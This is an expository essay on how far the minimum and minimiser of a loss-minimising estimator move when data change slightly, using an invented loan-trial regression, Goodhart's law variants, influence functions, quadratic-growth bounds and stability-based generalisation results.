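# Proxy sensitivity: how loss-minimising estimators depart from their targets when the data change slightly

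## The loss, the sample and the quantity sought

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample of data into a guess at something its user wants to know, such as how well a medicine works, how far demand drops when a price rises, or which settings of a neural network will label photographs correctly. Many common estimators work by minimisation. They score every candidate answer by how badly it fits the sample and return the one with the lowest score.

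The score is a proxy, a measurable objective that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. A better score usually goes with a better answer, otherwise the method would be useless. But the score depends on which observations are in the sample. If a few had been missing or different, another candidate might have scored best, and occasionally that candidate supports the opposite practical conclusion. "Proxy sensitivity" is a working label for these effects, not an established term. Statisticians study some of them as influence and robustness, and learning theorists study others as stability and overfitting.

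### A treatment effect by least squares

Suppose a lender runs a trial with 12,000 small household businesses. It offers a loan to 6,000 of them, chosen by lot, and a year later asks all 12,000 for their weekly profit. The average is 104 for those offered a loan (the treated group) and 100 for the rest (the control group). These numbers are invented, but the set-up is standard. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, apply the same regression to real trials of small loans.

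profit = β₀ + β₁ × treated + error

Here "treated" equals 1 for a household with an offer and 0 for a household without one. β₀ is the average profit without an offer, and β₁ is the difference an offer makes. The analyst has to choose values for both.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a candidate fits one observation. Least squares uses the squared error, so the loss for a household with profit y is (y − β₀ − β₁ × treated)². The estimator minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the 12,000 households. With a single yes-or-no variable, the empirical risk is lowest at β₀ = 100, the control average, and β₁ = 4, the difference between the two groups' averages. This pair is the minimiser, and the value of the empirical risk there is the minimum. If profits scatter around their group's average with a standard deviation of 100, the minimum is 100², or 10,000. The distinction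 matters because the minimiser can change a lot while the minimum barely changes.

The population risk is the expected loss over the distribution from which the sample came, in this case all the businesses that the lender might have enrolled. Nobody observes its minimiser, which might have β₁ = 3. The target quantity is what the lender wants to know or achieve, for example whether a loan programme in the next province would leave its customers better off. It need not be the minimiser of any loss.

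### Three gaps

Between the 4 in the lender's spreadsheet and a good decision, things can go wrong in three separate ways.

The sample may misrepresent the population. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) expresses this as a discrepancy, ξ = M − G. The goal G is a candidate's expected loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The measure M is the candidate's average loss on the training sample, also with its sign reversed. The discrepancy is the error in using the sample to estimate G for that candidate. Overfitting is a discrepancy of this kind, in which a model follows its training data so closely that its performance fails to carry over to new data. For a model as small as the lender's, a larger sample narrows the gap.

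A larger sample does not reduce the distance between the population minimiser and the target quantity. Least squares estimates a difference in averages, but the lender may care about the typical household, or about the few that a debt would ruin, and an average can rise while both do worse. The population may also be the wrong one. As Broderick and colleagues point out, surveyors fail to find some people and others refuse to answer. Even a perfectly random sample describes the population of the study and not the one that a later policy will affect, if only because the world changes in between. In other fields, the target cannot be written as a formula. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the example of being a good scientist, which institutions replace with the impact of someone's work, and then with a count of citations. Chatbot developers face a similar difficulty when they train a model against a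 reward fitted to people's preferences.

The remaining gap is between a small change in the objective and the resulting change in the answer. Take the candidate β₀ = 102, β₁ = 0, under which the loan has no effect. It misses each group's average by 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the average squared error, so its empirical risk is 10,004 against a minimum of 10,000. "The loan adds 4" and "the loan adds nothing" differ in empirical risk by only 0.04%, yet which of them is right is what the lender wants to know. A very small change in the objective can therefore move the minimiser from one conclusion to the other, even if the lender had enrolled the right households and cared about the right average.

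### Four ways to change the data

Researchers ask at least four versions of the question "What if the data had been a little different?" An estimate that is robust under one version can be fragile under another.

The mildest change is to replace one observation. Replacing an average treated household with one that earns 200 more raises the treated average, and therefore β₁, by 200/6,000, or about 0.03. This tests whether the estimate depends heavily on any single record. Learning theorists call a rule stable when every such replacement changes its output, or its loss, only a little. They care about stability because it affects how far a low loss on the training sample can be trusted.

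An analyst can instead delete the most influential set, which is the group of at most k observations whose removal changes a chosen result most, with k a small fraction of the sample. In the lender's trial, if profits follow a bell curve, some 137 of the 6,000 treated households earn at least 200 more than their group's average. The analyst can delete 120 of these, one per cent of the whole sample, without removing any anomalies or typing errors. The average of the remaining 5,880 then falls by at least 120 × 200/5,880, or about 4.1, so the estimated effect drops from 4 to just below zero.

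Broderick and colleagues use this calculation to assess how exposed a conclusion is to small, non-random departures from random sampling, such as people whom the surveyors could not trace, or a target population that differs a little from the one in the study. They do not offer it as a forecast. It would be a poor one, because it makes the treatment look worse by removing the best performers from the treated group, and households rarely go missing in that pattern. They recommend treating a result that fails as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding it.

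Adding contaminated observations is a harsher test than deletion in one respect, because a false record can contain any value, whereas deletion can only remove what is already in the sample. If a clerk adds one treated household with a profit of 6,000,000, the estimated effect jumps from 4 to roughly 1,000, and a larger error would shift it further. The two tests can therefore give different results. A single bad record can shift a least-squares estimate without limit, yet the estimate can survive the deletion of any one per cent of the sample if the effect is large compared with the scatter in the data.

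The last version is to draw a fresh sample by running the whole trial again with 12,000 other households from the same population. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across such repetitions. For the lender it is about 1.8, so roughly two repetitions in three would land within 1.8 of the population value. An estimate of 4 looks reasonably safe by that test, yet deleting one per cent of the households reversed it. With a hundred times as many households, the standard error would shrink to a tenth, about 0.18, but deleting one per cent would move the estimate as far as before, because the number of deleted households grows with the sample.

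### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from monetary economics. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A quantity that used to track the economy, for example, may stop tracking it once a central bank steers by it. Most people know a later version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang credit that sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) was about the spread of audit in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) places Keith Hoskin's rewording between Goodhart's version and Strathern's, and describes the law as popular wisdom that nobody formalised mathematically until a few recent attempts.

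Goodhart's law and proxy sensitivity overlap but are not the same. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative the harder someone optimises it. Studying proxy sensitivity involves keeping the degree of optimisation constant, since the estimator always reaches the minimum, and changing the measure slightly by changing the data.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can only see a metric M, and who permits just those states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

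In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus random noise. States with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have noise in their favour, so G is predictably lower than M. An estimator closely matches this variant if the states are candidate values of β₀ and β₁, M is their fit to the sample, G is their fit to the population, and the threshold on M is so high that only one candidate passes. By definition, that candidate fits the sample at least as well as the population minimiser does and fits the population no better, so some of its lead over the other candidates in the sample is luck. The match is imperfect because the simple model gives each state its own separate noise, while neighbouring candidates share a sample and their errors move together.

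Opinions differ on how serious this is. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric avoids it, as long as the metric is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat and offers Bayes' rule as the remedy. Both can be right, because someone who knows how noisy a metric is can adjust a high reading down by the proper amount and form realistic expectations about G, but she still can't tell which high readings were lucky. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also disputes the name, objecting that the original law does not seem to be about regression and that any natural definition wide enough to include regression becomes very broad. That seems a fair reading of Goodhart's sentence, though selection on error happens in estimation whatever people call it.

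The extremal variant arises when optimisation moves outside the range where the old relationship holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The fitted relationship may be too simple: a straight line does well in the observed range because the curved terms are small there, but selection then moves to where they are large. Or the regime itself may change, as when an anemometer reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Suppose the lender had offered loans of between 100 and 500, fitted a rising straight line of profit against loan size, and then looked for the most profitable loan. The line would predict the highest profit from the largest loan imaginable, which no household in the trial ever received. The harm comes from optimising over the line outside the data, not from fitting it. *Embedded Agency* accordingly relates the difference between regressional and extremal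 failure to the older distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply at some point as optimisation continues.

Causal failure requires someone to act on the world. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if nobody schemes and the planner read the original data correctly. An estimator on its own cannot fail in this way, since choosing β₁ = 4 doesn't change any household. The lender can fail in this way if it relies on the estimate to make so many loans in a town that the new businesses take one another's customers.

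Only the adversarial variant requires a strategic agent, someone with other goals who responds to the metric. The usual example is the story, possibly apocryphal, that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. Households that understate their profits because they expect poor businesses to get the next loan would be another example. A fixed table of past observations contains no such agent, so the adversarial variant does not describe minimising a loss on that table. Statisticians sometimes call the worst-case deletion of observations adversarial, but they mean a search over subsets of the sample, which can find 120 households whose removal reverses the result even if no household acted strategically.

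## How far the minimum and the minimiser move

Changing a few records replaces the empirical risk with a slightly different function. How far the minimiser moves depends on the shape of the objective and the size of the change, and working it out needs no probability. Write F(θ) for the original objective, where θ is a candidate such as the lender's pair β₀ and β₁, and F(θ) + d(θ) for the objective after the change. The disturbance d may be positive for some candidates and negative for others, so let D be its largest absolute value over all candidates. Let θ̂ be the minimiser of F and θ̃ the minimiser of F + d.

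### The minimum

The minimum cannot move by more than D. The proof takes two lines:

min(F + d) ≤ F(θ̂) + d(θ̂) ≤ min F + D

min F ≤ F(θ̃) = min(F + d) − d(θ̃) ≤ min(F + d) + D

Each line uses only the fact that a minimum is no higher than the value at any particular candidate.

Nearly the same argument limits how far F(θ̃) can be above the minimum of F. The change raises the loss at θ̂ by at most D and lowers the loss at θ̃ by at most D, so θ̃ can minimise the new loss only if F(θ̃) is within 2D of the minimum of F. Nguyen, Westerhout and Guo (2026), in *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness*, prove both bounds in a form that requires neither a continuous objective nor a minimiser. Their example of an objective without a minimiser is the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals x except at 0, where it equals 1. Its values get arbitrarily close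 to 0 but never reach it. For near-minimisers, whose loss is within some tolerance δ of the lowest possible value, the 2D bound becomes 2D + δ. This is useful in practice because a computer usually stops at a near-minimiser.

For the lender, moving β₁ a distance t from 4 and refitting β₀ adds t²/4 to the empirical risk. Suppose a change in the data shifts each candidate's average loss by at most 2, which is 0.02% of the original minimum of 10,000. The new minimum then lies between 9,998 and 10,002. The new minimiser's original average loss must have been within 4 of the old minimum, so its β₁ lies between 0, which means no effect, and 8.

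D has to cover every candidate, however implausible. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability of non-unique convex Empirical Risk* (Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat, 2026) gives the example ½(εx − 1)², where ε is a small positive number. At any fixed x, this function approaches the constant ½ as ε shrinks. But its minimum is 0 for every positive ε, at x = 1/ε, so the minimum jumps from 0 to ½ in the limit and the minimiser goes to infinity. The bound still holds because D is infinite, since for every positive ε the function rises arbitrarily far above ½ at large x.

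### Two classifiers

Nothing so far limits the distance between θ̂ and θ̃, and there may be no sensible way to define one. Suppose an analyst chooses between two classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, by counting their errors on 100 cases. Classifier A misclassifies 30 cases, and classifier B misclassifies 31 others. The analyst chooses A, and the minimum loss, A's error rate, is 0.300.

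If we delete two of the cases that only B gets wrong, A still makes 30 errors, but out of 98 cases, so its error rate is 0.306. B makes 29, a rate of 0.296, and becomes the minimiser. The minimum has moved from 0.300 to 0.296. D is 0.014, the change in B's error rate, so the move is well within the bound.

But A and B disagree on 61 of the original 100 cases. If the cases are loan applications, 61 applicants get a different decision depending on whether two records were in the file. Refining the error count would not help, because two quite different classifiers have almost the same score.

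### A nearly flat valley

The same thing happens when candidates vary continuously. Suppose the lender also sent an information letter to exactly the households that got a loan offer. A regression with separate coefficients for the offer and the letter can then determine only their sum, which is 4. Coefficients of 4 and 0 fit the data as well as 0 and 4, or 104 and −100.

Suppose next that one control household received the letter by mistake, and that the other 5,999 average 100. Only this household separates the two coefficients, so least squares fits its profit perfectly. If it earned 300, the letter's estimated effect is 200 and the loan's is −196. If it earned 50, the letter's is −50 and the loan's is 54. Replacing one household among 12,000 therefore moves each estimate by 250. The minimum is the same in both cases, because this household's error is zero and the other households' errors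 don't change.

The empirical risk has a long, nearly flat valley here. Shifting an amount t from the loan's coefficient to the letter's changes the prediction for only one household, so it adds t²/12,000 to the empirical risk. A shift of 100 adds less than 1 to a minimum of roughly 10,000. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, the core difficulty in showing that empirical risk minimisers are stable is that a small change in one term of the average can move the minimiser far along such a valley.

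### What growth guarantees

To limit the minimiser's movement, the objective has to rise away from its minimum. The usual requirement is quadratic growth with a constant m > 0:

F(θ) ≥ min F + (m/2) × (distance from θ to θ̂)²

Since F(θ̃) is within 2D of the minimum, (m/2) × distance² is at most 2D, and therefore

distance from θ̂ to θ̃ ≤ 2√(D/m)

Bounja and colleagues also obtain this bound. It is the best possible without further assumptions, since if F is exactly quadratic, a disturbance that adds D at θ̂ and subtracts D at a point 2√(D/m) away makes the disturbed function equal at the two points. Because of the square root, making D a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller.

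D is also a crude measure of disturbance. Adding 5 to every candidate's loss gives D = 5 and moves nothing. What matters is how differently the change treats θ̂ and θ̃. Suppose that d is k-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two candidates differ by at most k times the distance between them. Because θ̃ does at least as well as θ̂ on the disturbed objective,

(m/2) × distance² ≤ F(θ̃) − F(θ̂) ≤ d(θ̂) − d(θ̃) ≤ k × distance

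and dividing by the distance gives a bound of 2k/m. There is no square root this time, so halving the disturbance halves the bound.

The factor of 2 disappears if the disturbed objective grows at the same rate around its own minimiser. Adding the growth inequalities for the two objectives gives m × distance² ≤ k × distance, so the distance is at most k/m. *Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential* (2012) uses this argument for linear disturbances, which tilt the objective. A lemma in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses slopes instead, and requires only one of the two objectives to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least m everywhere. At θ̃ the slopes of F and d cancel, so F's slope there is at most k. A strongly convex function's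 slope is at least m times the distance from its minimiser, so the distance is again at most k/m.

The stability theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* assumes that the average loss has curvature of at least m and that each observation's loss is L-Lipschitz. Replacing one of n observations then changes the average loss by a function that is 2L/n-Lipschitz, so the minimiser moves by at most 2L/(mn) and the loss at any new observation changes by at most 2L²/(mn). Squared error is Lipschitz only when the candidates and the data are bounded, which is why one household with a profit of six million can badly distort the lender's estimate.

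Bounds of this type hold only if the function grows sufficiently fast around its minimiser. Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024), in *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers*, show that growth of order p around a strict local minimiser is equivalent to a bound on its movement under a tilt of size k, proportional to k raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For p = 2 the bound is proportional to k, and their constant reproduces 2k/m. For p = 4 it is proportional to the cube root of k. Tilting x⁴ by 0.001 moves its minimiser by about 0.063, or 63 times the tilt, and a tilt a thousand times smaller still moves it by 0.0063. The equivalence extends from tilts to all Lipschitz disturbances, so proving that the minimiser moves in proportion to every small disturbance also proves quadratic growth.

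The constant m has to hold across all the candidates under consideration, so it can be much smaller than the curvature at the minimiser. Suppose F has two narrow valleys a distance 2 apart, with floors at 0 and 0.001. However steep the valleys are, F at the bottom of the higher one is only 0.001 above its minimum, so (m/2) × 2² can be no more than 0.001, and m no more than 0.0005. Raising F by slightly more than 0.0005 in the lower valley and lowering it by the same amount in the higher one moves the minimiser to the other valley. Domínguez Corella and Lê avoid this problem by considering only candidates within a fixed radius of the local minimiser, so their guarantee does not cover jumps between valleys.

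### Changing the weight of one observation

When the objective is smooth, calculus gives the actual movement to first order, where the bounds give only a ceiling. Take one observation with loss ℓ(θ) and give it a little extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes F(θ) + εℓ(θ). Let θ(ε) be the minimiser and V(ε) the minimum. Differentiating V(ε) = F(θ(ε)) + εℓ(θ(ε)) gives

V′(ε) = (slope of the objective at θ(ε)) × θ′(ε) + ℓ(θ(ε))

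The slope is zero at a minimiser, so the term containing θ′ vanishes, and only ℓ(θ̂) remains at ε = 0. This is the envelope theorem. To first order, the minimum changes as if the minimiser had not moved.

For the minimiser, start from the condition that the slope is zero. Write g for the gradient of ℓ at θ̂, which lists its slopes in each parameter, and H for the Hessian of F, the matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature. Differentiating the condition with respect to ε gives Hθ′ + g = 0, and therefore

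θ′(0) = −H⁻¹g

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) derives the formula for an empirical risk that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with an invertible Hessian H. The formula gives the observation's influence score for the fitted parameters, a quantity used heavily in robust statistics. If H is small in some direction, H⁻¹ is large in that direction, so an ordinary observation can move the fitted parameters a long way.

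Differentiating the minimum a second time connects the two results:

V″(0) = g · θ′(0) = −gᵀH⁻¹g

The second derivative of the minimum therefore contains the first derivative of the minimiser. Pacaud (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming*, gives the general version, which adds a term for the objective's curvature in the quantity that changes. That term is zero here because the objective is linear in ε. To first order, the minimum changes by ε times the observation's loss, and the movement of the minimiser contributes only at order ε².

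In the lender's trial, suppose we delete a treated household that earns 200 more than its group's average, which amounts to setting ε = −1/12,000. (Dividing by 11,999 afterwards instead of 12,000 rescales the objective without moving its minimiser.) The household's loss is 200² = 40,000, so the minimum falls by about 3.33. The inverse-Hessian formula gives θ′ = 400 for β₁, so the estimated effect falls by 400/12,000, or 0.033, in line with the direct calculation. This change in the estimate contributes less than 0.0006 to the fall in the minimum.

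*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) applies the derivative to arbitrary changes in the weights. Once H has been inverted or factorised, each new set of weights requires only one matrix-vector multiplication. For large neural networks, H is too big to invert or factorise, so researchers use approximations. Even with the exact H, the derivative gives only a first-order approximation to the change in the estimate. Deleting 120 treated households that each earn 200 above the average lowers the lender's estimate by 4.08, while adding up the 120 derivatives gives 4.00. The two differ because the formula holds H fixed, while deletion leaves fewer treated households to average over.

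The derivative can also fail to exist. Suppose the lender requires that β₁ not be negative. As the data worsen, the estimate falls with the unconstrained one until it reaches zero, then stays there, so its left and right derivatives differ at the point where it first reaches zero. Pacaud gives conditions that rule out such corners, and weaker conditions under which one-sided derivatives still exist. For larger changes he describes path-following methods, which divide the change into steps and recompute the derivative at each. Even without constraints, the formula tracks only one local minimum and does not show when another becomes the lowest.

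### A worked quadratic

The simplest curved objective is F(x) = hx²/2, which has curvature h and a minimum of 0 at x = 0. Adding a linear term gx with slope g = 0.1 moves the minimiser to x = −g/h and lowers the minimum to −g²/(2h).

| | h = 10 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the minimiser moves | 0.01 | 1 |
| Bound from the Lipschitz condition, 2k/m | 0.02 | 2 |
| Bound from D, for x between −1 and 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
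| Change in the minimum | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| Original objective at the new minimiser | +0.0005 | +0.05 |

The same tilt moves the minimiser a hundred times further when the curvature is a hundred times smaller. At h = 10, the bound from D is twenty times the actual movement, because it also covers nonlinear disturbances that can move the minimiser much further than a linear one.

As the last two rows show, moving from 0 to −g/h lowers the disturbed objective by g²/(2h) and raises the original by the same amount. If the user cares about the original, optimising the disturbed objective as a proxy improves the score but worsens the result, leaving a gap of g²/h between them. An analyst with access only to the disturbed objective cannot detect this gap from the score. For a given g, the gap is largest where the curvature h is smallest.

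In this example, the minimum is V(g) = −g²/(2h). Its derivative in g is the minimiser, −g/h, and its second derivative is the rate at which the minimiser moves as g changes, −1/h.

### Several minimisers at once

If several candidates tie for the lowest value, there is no single minimiser, and the object to study is the solution set, which contains all of them. The minimum still has a derivative in each direction, equal to the smallest of the tied candidates' derivatives in that direction. This is the version for minima of Danskin's theorem, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states for maxima.

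Deleting a single case that only B gets wrong makes the two classifiers tie, with 30 errors each in 99 cases. Raising the weight of another case that only B gets wrong then increases B's loss but not A's, so A is the minimiser and the minimum stays the same. Lowering that weight reduces B's loss, so B is the minimiser and the minimum falls. The minimum therefore has a kink at the tie, where the minimiser switches from one classifier to the other.

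Bounja and colleagues call a convex problem stable if, whenever the data approach a limit and a sequence of minimisers converges, it converges to a minimiser of the limiting problem. They prove that the solution sets are stable and the minimum changes continuously under two conditions. First, the minimisers must stay in a bounded region, which rules out the escape to infinity in ½(εx − 1)². Second, the objectives must satisfy Mosco convergence, which has two requirements. Along any converging sequence of candidates, the disturbed values must not settle below the limiting objective's value at the limit. Every candidate must also be the limit of some sequence along which the disturbed values do not settle above the limiting objective's value at that candidate. In infinite-dimensional problems, the requirement about values below must also hold for sequences that converge only weakly.

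This guarantee ensures only that minimisers of the perturbed problem lie near some minimiser of the original, which may not be the one an analyst reported. When ½(εx − 1)² is minimised over the interval from −R to R, the only minimiser for every small positive ε is R, but at ε = 0 the function is flat and every point in the interval is a minimiser. The problem counts as stable because R belongs to the interval. But an analyst who reported 0, a correct minimiser at ε = 0, would have to report R after an arbitrarily small increase in ε. Bounja and colleagues acknowledge that stability holds here only "in a degenerate sense".

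The same problem arises with the lender's letter. Before the mistaken delivery, the solution set was a line containing every pair of coefficients with the right sum. Afterwards the minimiser was either −196 and 200 or 54 and −50, and both pairs lie within a few hundredths of that line. The quadratic-growth bound can therefore hold when distance is measured to the nearest point of the solution set, even though the one coefficient the lender wants moves by hundreds. A stable solution set is enough to predict the profits of households that get both the offer and the letter, but estimating the effect of the loan on its own requires knowing the position along the line.

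A common remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients and so ensures growth of at least λ in the coefficients. With λ = 0.01, the loan's coefficient is about 0.3 if the misdirected household earned 300 and about 2.4 if it earned 50, a difference of about 2, compared with 250 without the penalty. If no letter is misdirected, the ridge coefficients are roughly 2 for the loan and 2 for the letter.

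This last answer is very stable, but only because the penalty pulls the coefficients towards equality, so the lender learns nothing about the loan from it. Bounja and colleagues point out more generally that a stable regularised answer does not show that the underlying problem is stable, and that the instability can return as λ shrinks to zero. Ridge may still be a good choice for prediction, or when there is independent reason to expect small effects.

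### Worst cases and typical data

All these bounds hold for every disturbance of a given size, so an analyst cannot use them to judge how far the minimiser will probably move. That distance depends partly on the direction of the disturbance. Suppose an objective has curvature 10 in one parameter and 0.1 in another. A tilt of 0.1 along the steep parameter moves the minimiser by 0.01, while the same tilt along the shallow one moves it by 1. The bound k/m uses the smaller curvature, so it is 1 in either case.

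The difference grows with sample size. Escande (2023), in *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks*, compares guarantees for estimating a mean from n random observations. Bounding the largest disturbance over all candidates and then applying the growth condition gives a bound on the squared distance that shrinks like 1/√n, whereas for well-behaved data the squared distance itself shrinks like 1/n. With 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, the bound on the distance is 0.1 and the distance itself is 0.01. Escande attributes the gap to general-purpose techniques that ignore the problem's structure, particularly how the objective behaves around its minimisers. Neighbouring candidates are scored on the same sample, so they share most of the sampling error, and it cancels when the estimator compares them.

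Even in the small classifier example, the worst-case deletion of two cases changes the winner, while a typical one does not. B becomes the winner only if both deleted cases come from the 31 that B alone gets wrong. Of the 4,950 possible pairs from the 100 cases, 465 (about 9%) meet that condition. Another 24% produce a tie, and A still wins in the remaining two-thirds.

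## What random sampling does to the minimiser

Disturbances from random sampling have more structure than the worst cases behind the earlier bounds, so an analyst can calculate their average effect. Let R(θ) be the population risk and θ* its minimiser. The empirical risk equals R(θ) plus a sampling error, which averages to zero for any candidate fixed in advance. The error does not average to zero at the fitted candidate θ̂, because minimisation favours candidates whose sampling error happens to be low. Optimism is the amount by which the loss on the training sample understates the population risk of the fitted model.

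### The size of the optimism

Near θ*, the population risk is approximately quadratic with Hessian H, and the sampling error is approximately a constant plus a linear term. The slope of the linear term is ḡ, the average of the n observations' loss gradients at θ*. The population risk has zero gradient at its minimiser, so a single observation's gradient at θ* has mean zero. If J is the covariance matrix of that gradient, ḡ has mean zero and covariance J/n.

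In the one-parameter quadratic of the previous section, a tilt of slope g lowered the minimum by g²/(2h) and raised the original objective at the new minimiser by the same amount. With several parameters, g²/(2h) becomes ½ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ. Its average over samples is

½ E[ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ] = tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. On the sample, the fitted parameter therefore looks better than θ* by about tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n). In the population, it is worse than θ* by about the same amount. The sample's average loss at θ* is right on average, since θ* does not depend on the sample, so the two amounts add up. The expected gap between the fitted model's population risk and its training loss is about tr(H⁻¹J)/n.

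The formula is exact for estimating a mean when the loss is half the squared distance to the observation. Suppose there are 500 observations in 50 dimensions, with each coordinate normal with variance 1. The minimiser is the sample average, and H and J are both the identity matrix, so tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n) is 50/1,000 = 0.05. The true mean has a population risk of 25, half the sum of the 50 variances. The sample average has an expected training loss of 24.95 and an expected population risk of 25.05, a gap of 0.10.

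In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) use mean estimation to show that curvature and noise are separate quantities. If each coordinate had variance 4, H would still be the identity but J would be four times as large, and the gap would rise to 0.40. They conclude that predicting the gap from curvature alone must fail in some cases. They trace the formula to a criterion that Takeuchi published in 1976. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correct, J equals H, the trace is the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to Akaike's better-known criterion.

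These figures are averages over many samples. In a single sample, the average loss at the true mean varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than twice the gap, so the training loss can easily exceed the population risk. But most of this variation cancels when the estimator compares neighbouring candidates.

For the lender's regression, the formula gives an optimism on the sample of about 0.83 per coefficient. If the loan had no effect, the fitted pair would beat the best no-effect candidate by 0.83 on average. Its actual lead is 4, nearly five times as much, which is fairly large compared with what luck usually produces. The ratio is the square of 4/1.8, the estimate divided by its standard error.

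### When the approximation fails

The derivation assumes independent observations from one population, a loss that is smooth near θ*, and gradients with finite variance. It also assumes that the population loss has a single minimiser, which is not on the edge of the permitted region, that H is invertible, and that the sample is large enough that θ̂ falls where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

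Neural networks usually violate these conditions. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) reduces the conditions to a unique minimiser and an approximately normal estimator, and points out that networks have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but not the function, so the minimiser is not unique. A large network's loss also has no curvature in many directions, so H has no inverse. For this reason, *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (2021) rules out Takeuchi's criterion for models with more parameters than the data can determine.

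One workaround is to drop the directions in which the curvature is close to zero, as Thomas and colleagues do. Another is to add a small constant to every curvature. Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures on four datasets and compared approximations of the criterion with the measured gap. The two correlated well near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model during training, but the correlation disappeared outside that regime. The boundary is uncertain, because Naganuma and colleagues judged closeness to the regime by the ratio of parameters to observations, which they admit is not a sufficient test.

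### Replacing one observation

A different argument gives the expected gap exactly, at any sample size and without assuming any curvature. The only assumptions are that the observations are drawn independently from the same population and that the estimator ignores their order.

Take a sample z₁, …, zₙ and a fresh observation z′. Let θ̂ be the fit to the original sample, and θ̂ᵢ the fit after z′ has replaced zᵢ. Since z′ played no part in choosing θ̂, the expected population risk of the fit is E ℓ(θ̂, z′). The expected training loss is E ℓ(θ̂, zᵢ), which is the same for every i because order does not matter. Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. Both come from the same population, so the expectation stays the same, and E ℓ(θ̂, zᵢ) = E ℓ(θ̂ᵢ, z′). Subtracting gives

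E[population risk − training loss] = E[ℓ(θ̂, z′) − ℓ(θ̂ᵢ, z′)]

The right-hand side is how much the loss on a new observation falls, on average, when the rule trains on it in place of an old one. In the 50-dimensional example, putting z′ into the sample pulls the sample average slightly towards z′, which lowers the expected loss on z′ from 25.05 to 24.95.

The average amount of overfitting equals the average effect of replacing one observation, provided that effect is measured as the change in loss on the replacement. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) prove this identity in *Stability and Generalization* and build their theory on it.

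### The price of regularisation

To draw conclusions about a single sample, Bousquet and Elisseeff need a stricter property, uniform stability. A rule has uniform stability β if removing any one observation from any sample changes the loss at every possible observation by at most β. Replacing an observation means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

Their main examples are penalised rules. Suppose that a linear rule minimises the empirical risk plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose also that the loss is convex in the prediction, that it changes by at most σ when the prediction changes by 1, and that every input vector has length at most κ. Then

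β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn)

The constant depends on whether an observation is removed or replaced and on how the penalty is scaled, and authors mix these conventions. The bound above is for removal, with a penalty of λ times the squared coefficients. For replacement it doubles to σ²κ²/(λn). If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared coefficients, as in the ridge example of the previous section, both bounds double, so the bound for replacement becomes 2σ²κ²/(λn). This agrees with the earlier bound of 2L²/(mn) for strongly convex objectives. In the lecture notes *Algorithmic Stability*, Zhang defines stability by replacement and uses the halved penalty, but quotes the constant for removal.

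With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 observations, β is at most 0.005 and the expected gap is at most 0.01. The guarantee for a single sample is much weaker. For support vector regression, a penalised method that ignores small errors, it adds a margin of about 2.6 at 95% confidence when targets lie between 0 and 1. A margin that large makes the guarantee useless, because always predicting zero gives a loss of at most 1. At λ = 1, the margin falls to about 0.04.

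A larger λ therefore makes the guarantee useful, but it also moves the minimiser away from its target. Zhang works this out for the mean, where a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the estimate gives the sample average divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, replacing an observation moves the estimate half as far as it would without the penalty, but the estimate now converges to half the true mean as the sample grows. Suppose the true mean in the 50-dimensional problem lies at distance 2 from the origin. Setting λ = 1 halves the gap between training loss and population risk, from 0.10 to 0.05, but raises the population risk from 25.05 to 25.51, so a small gap does not show that the estimate is good. A much lighter penalty, λ = 0.025, lowers the population risk, but only by about 0.001.

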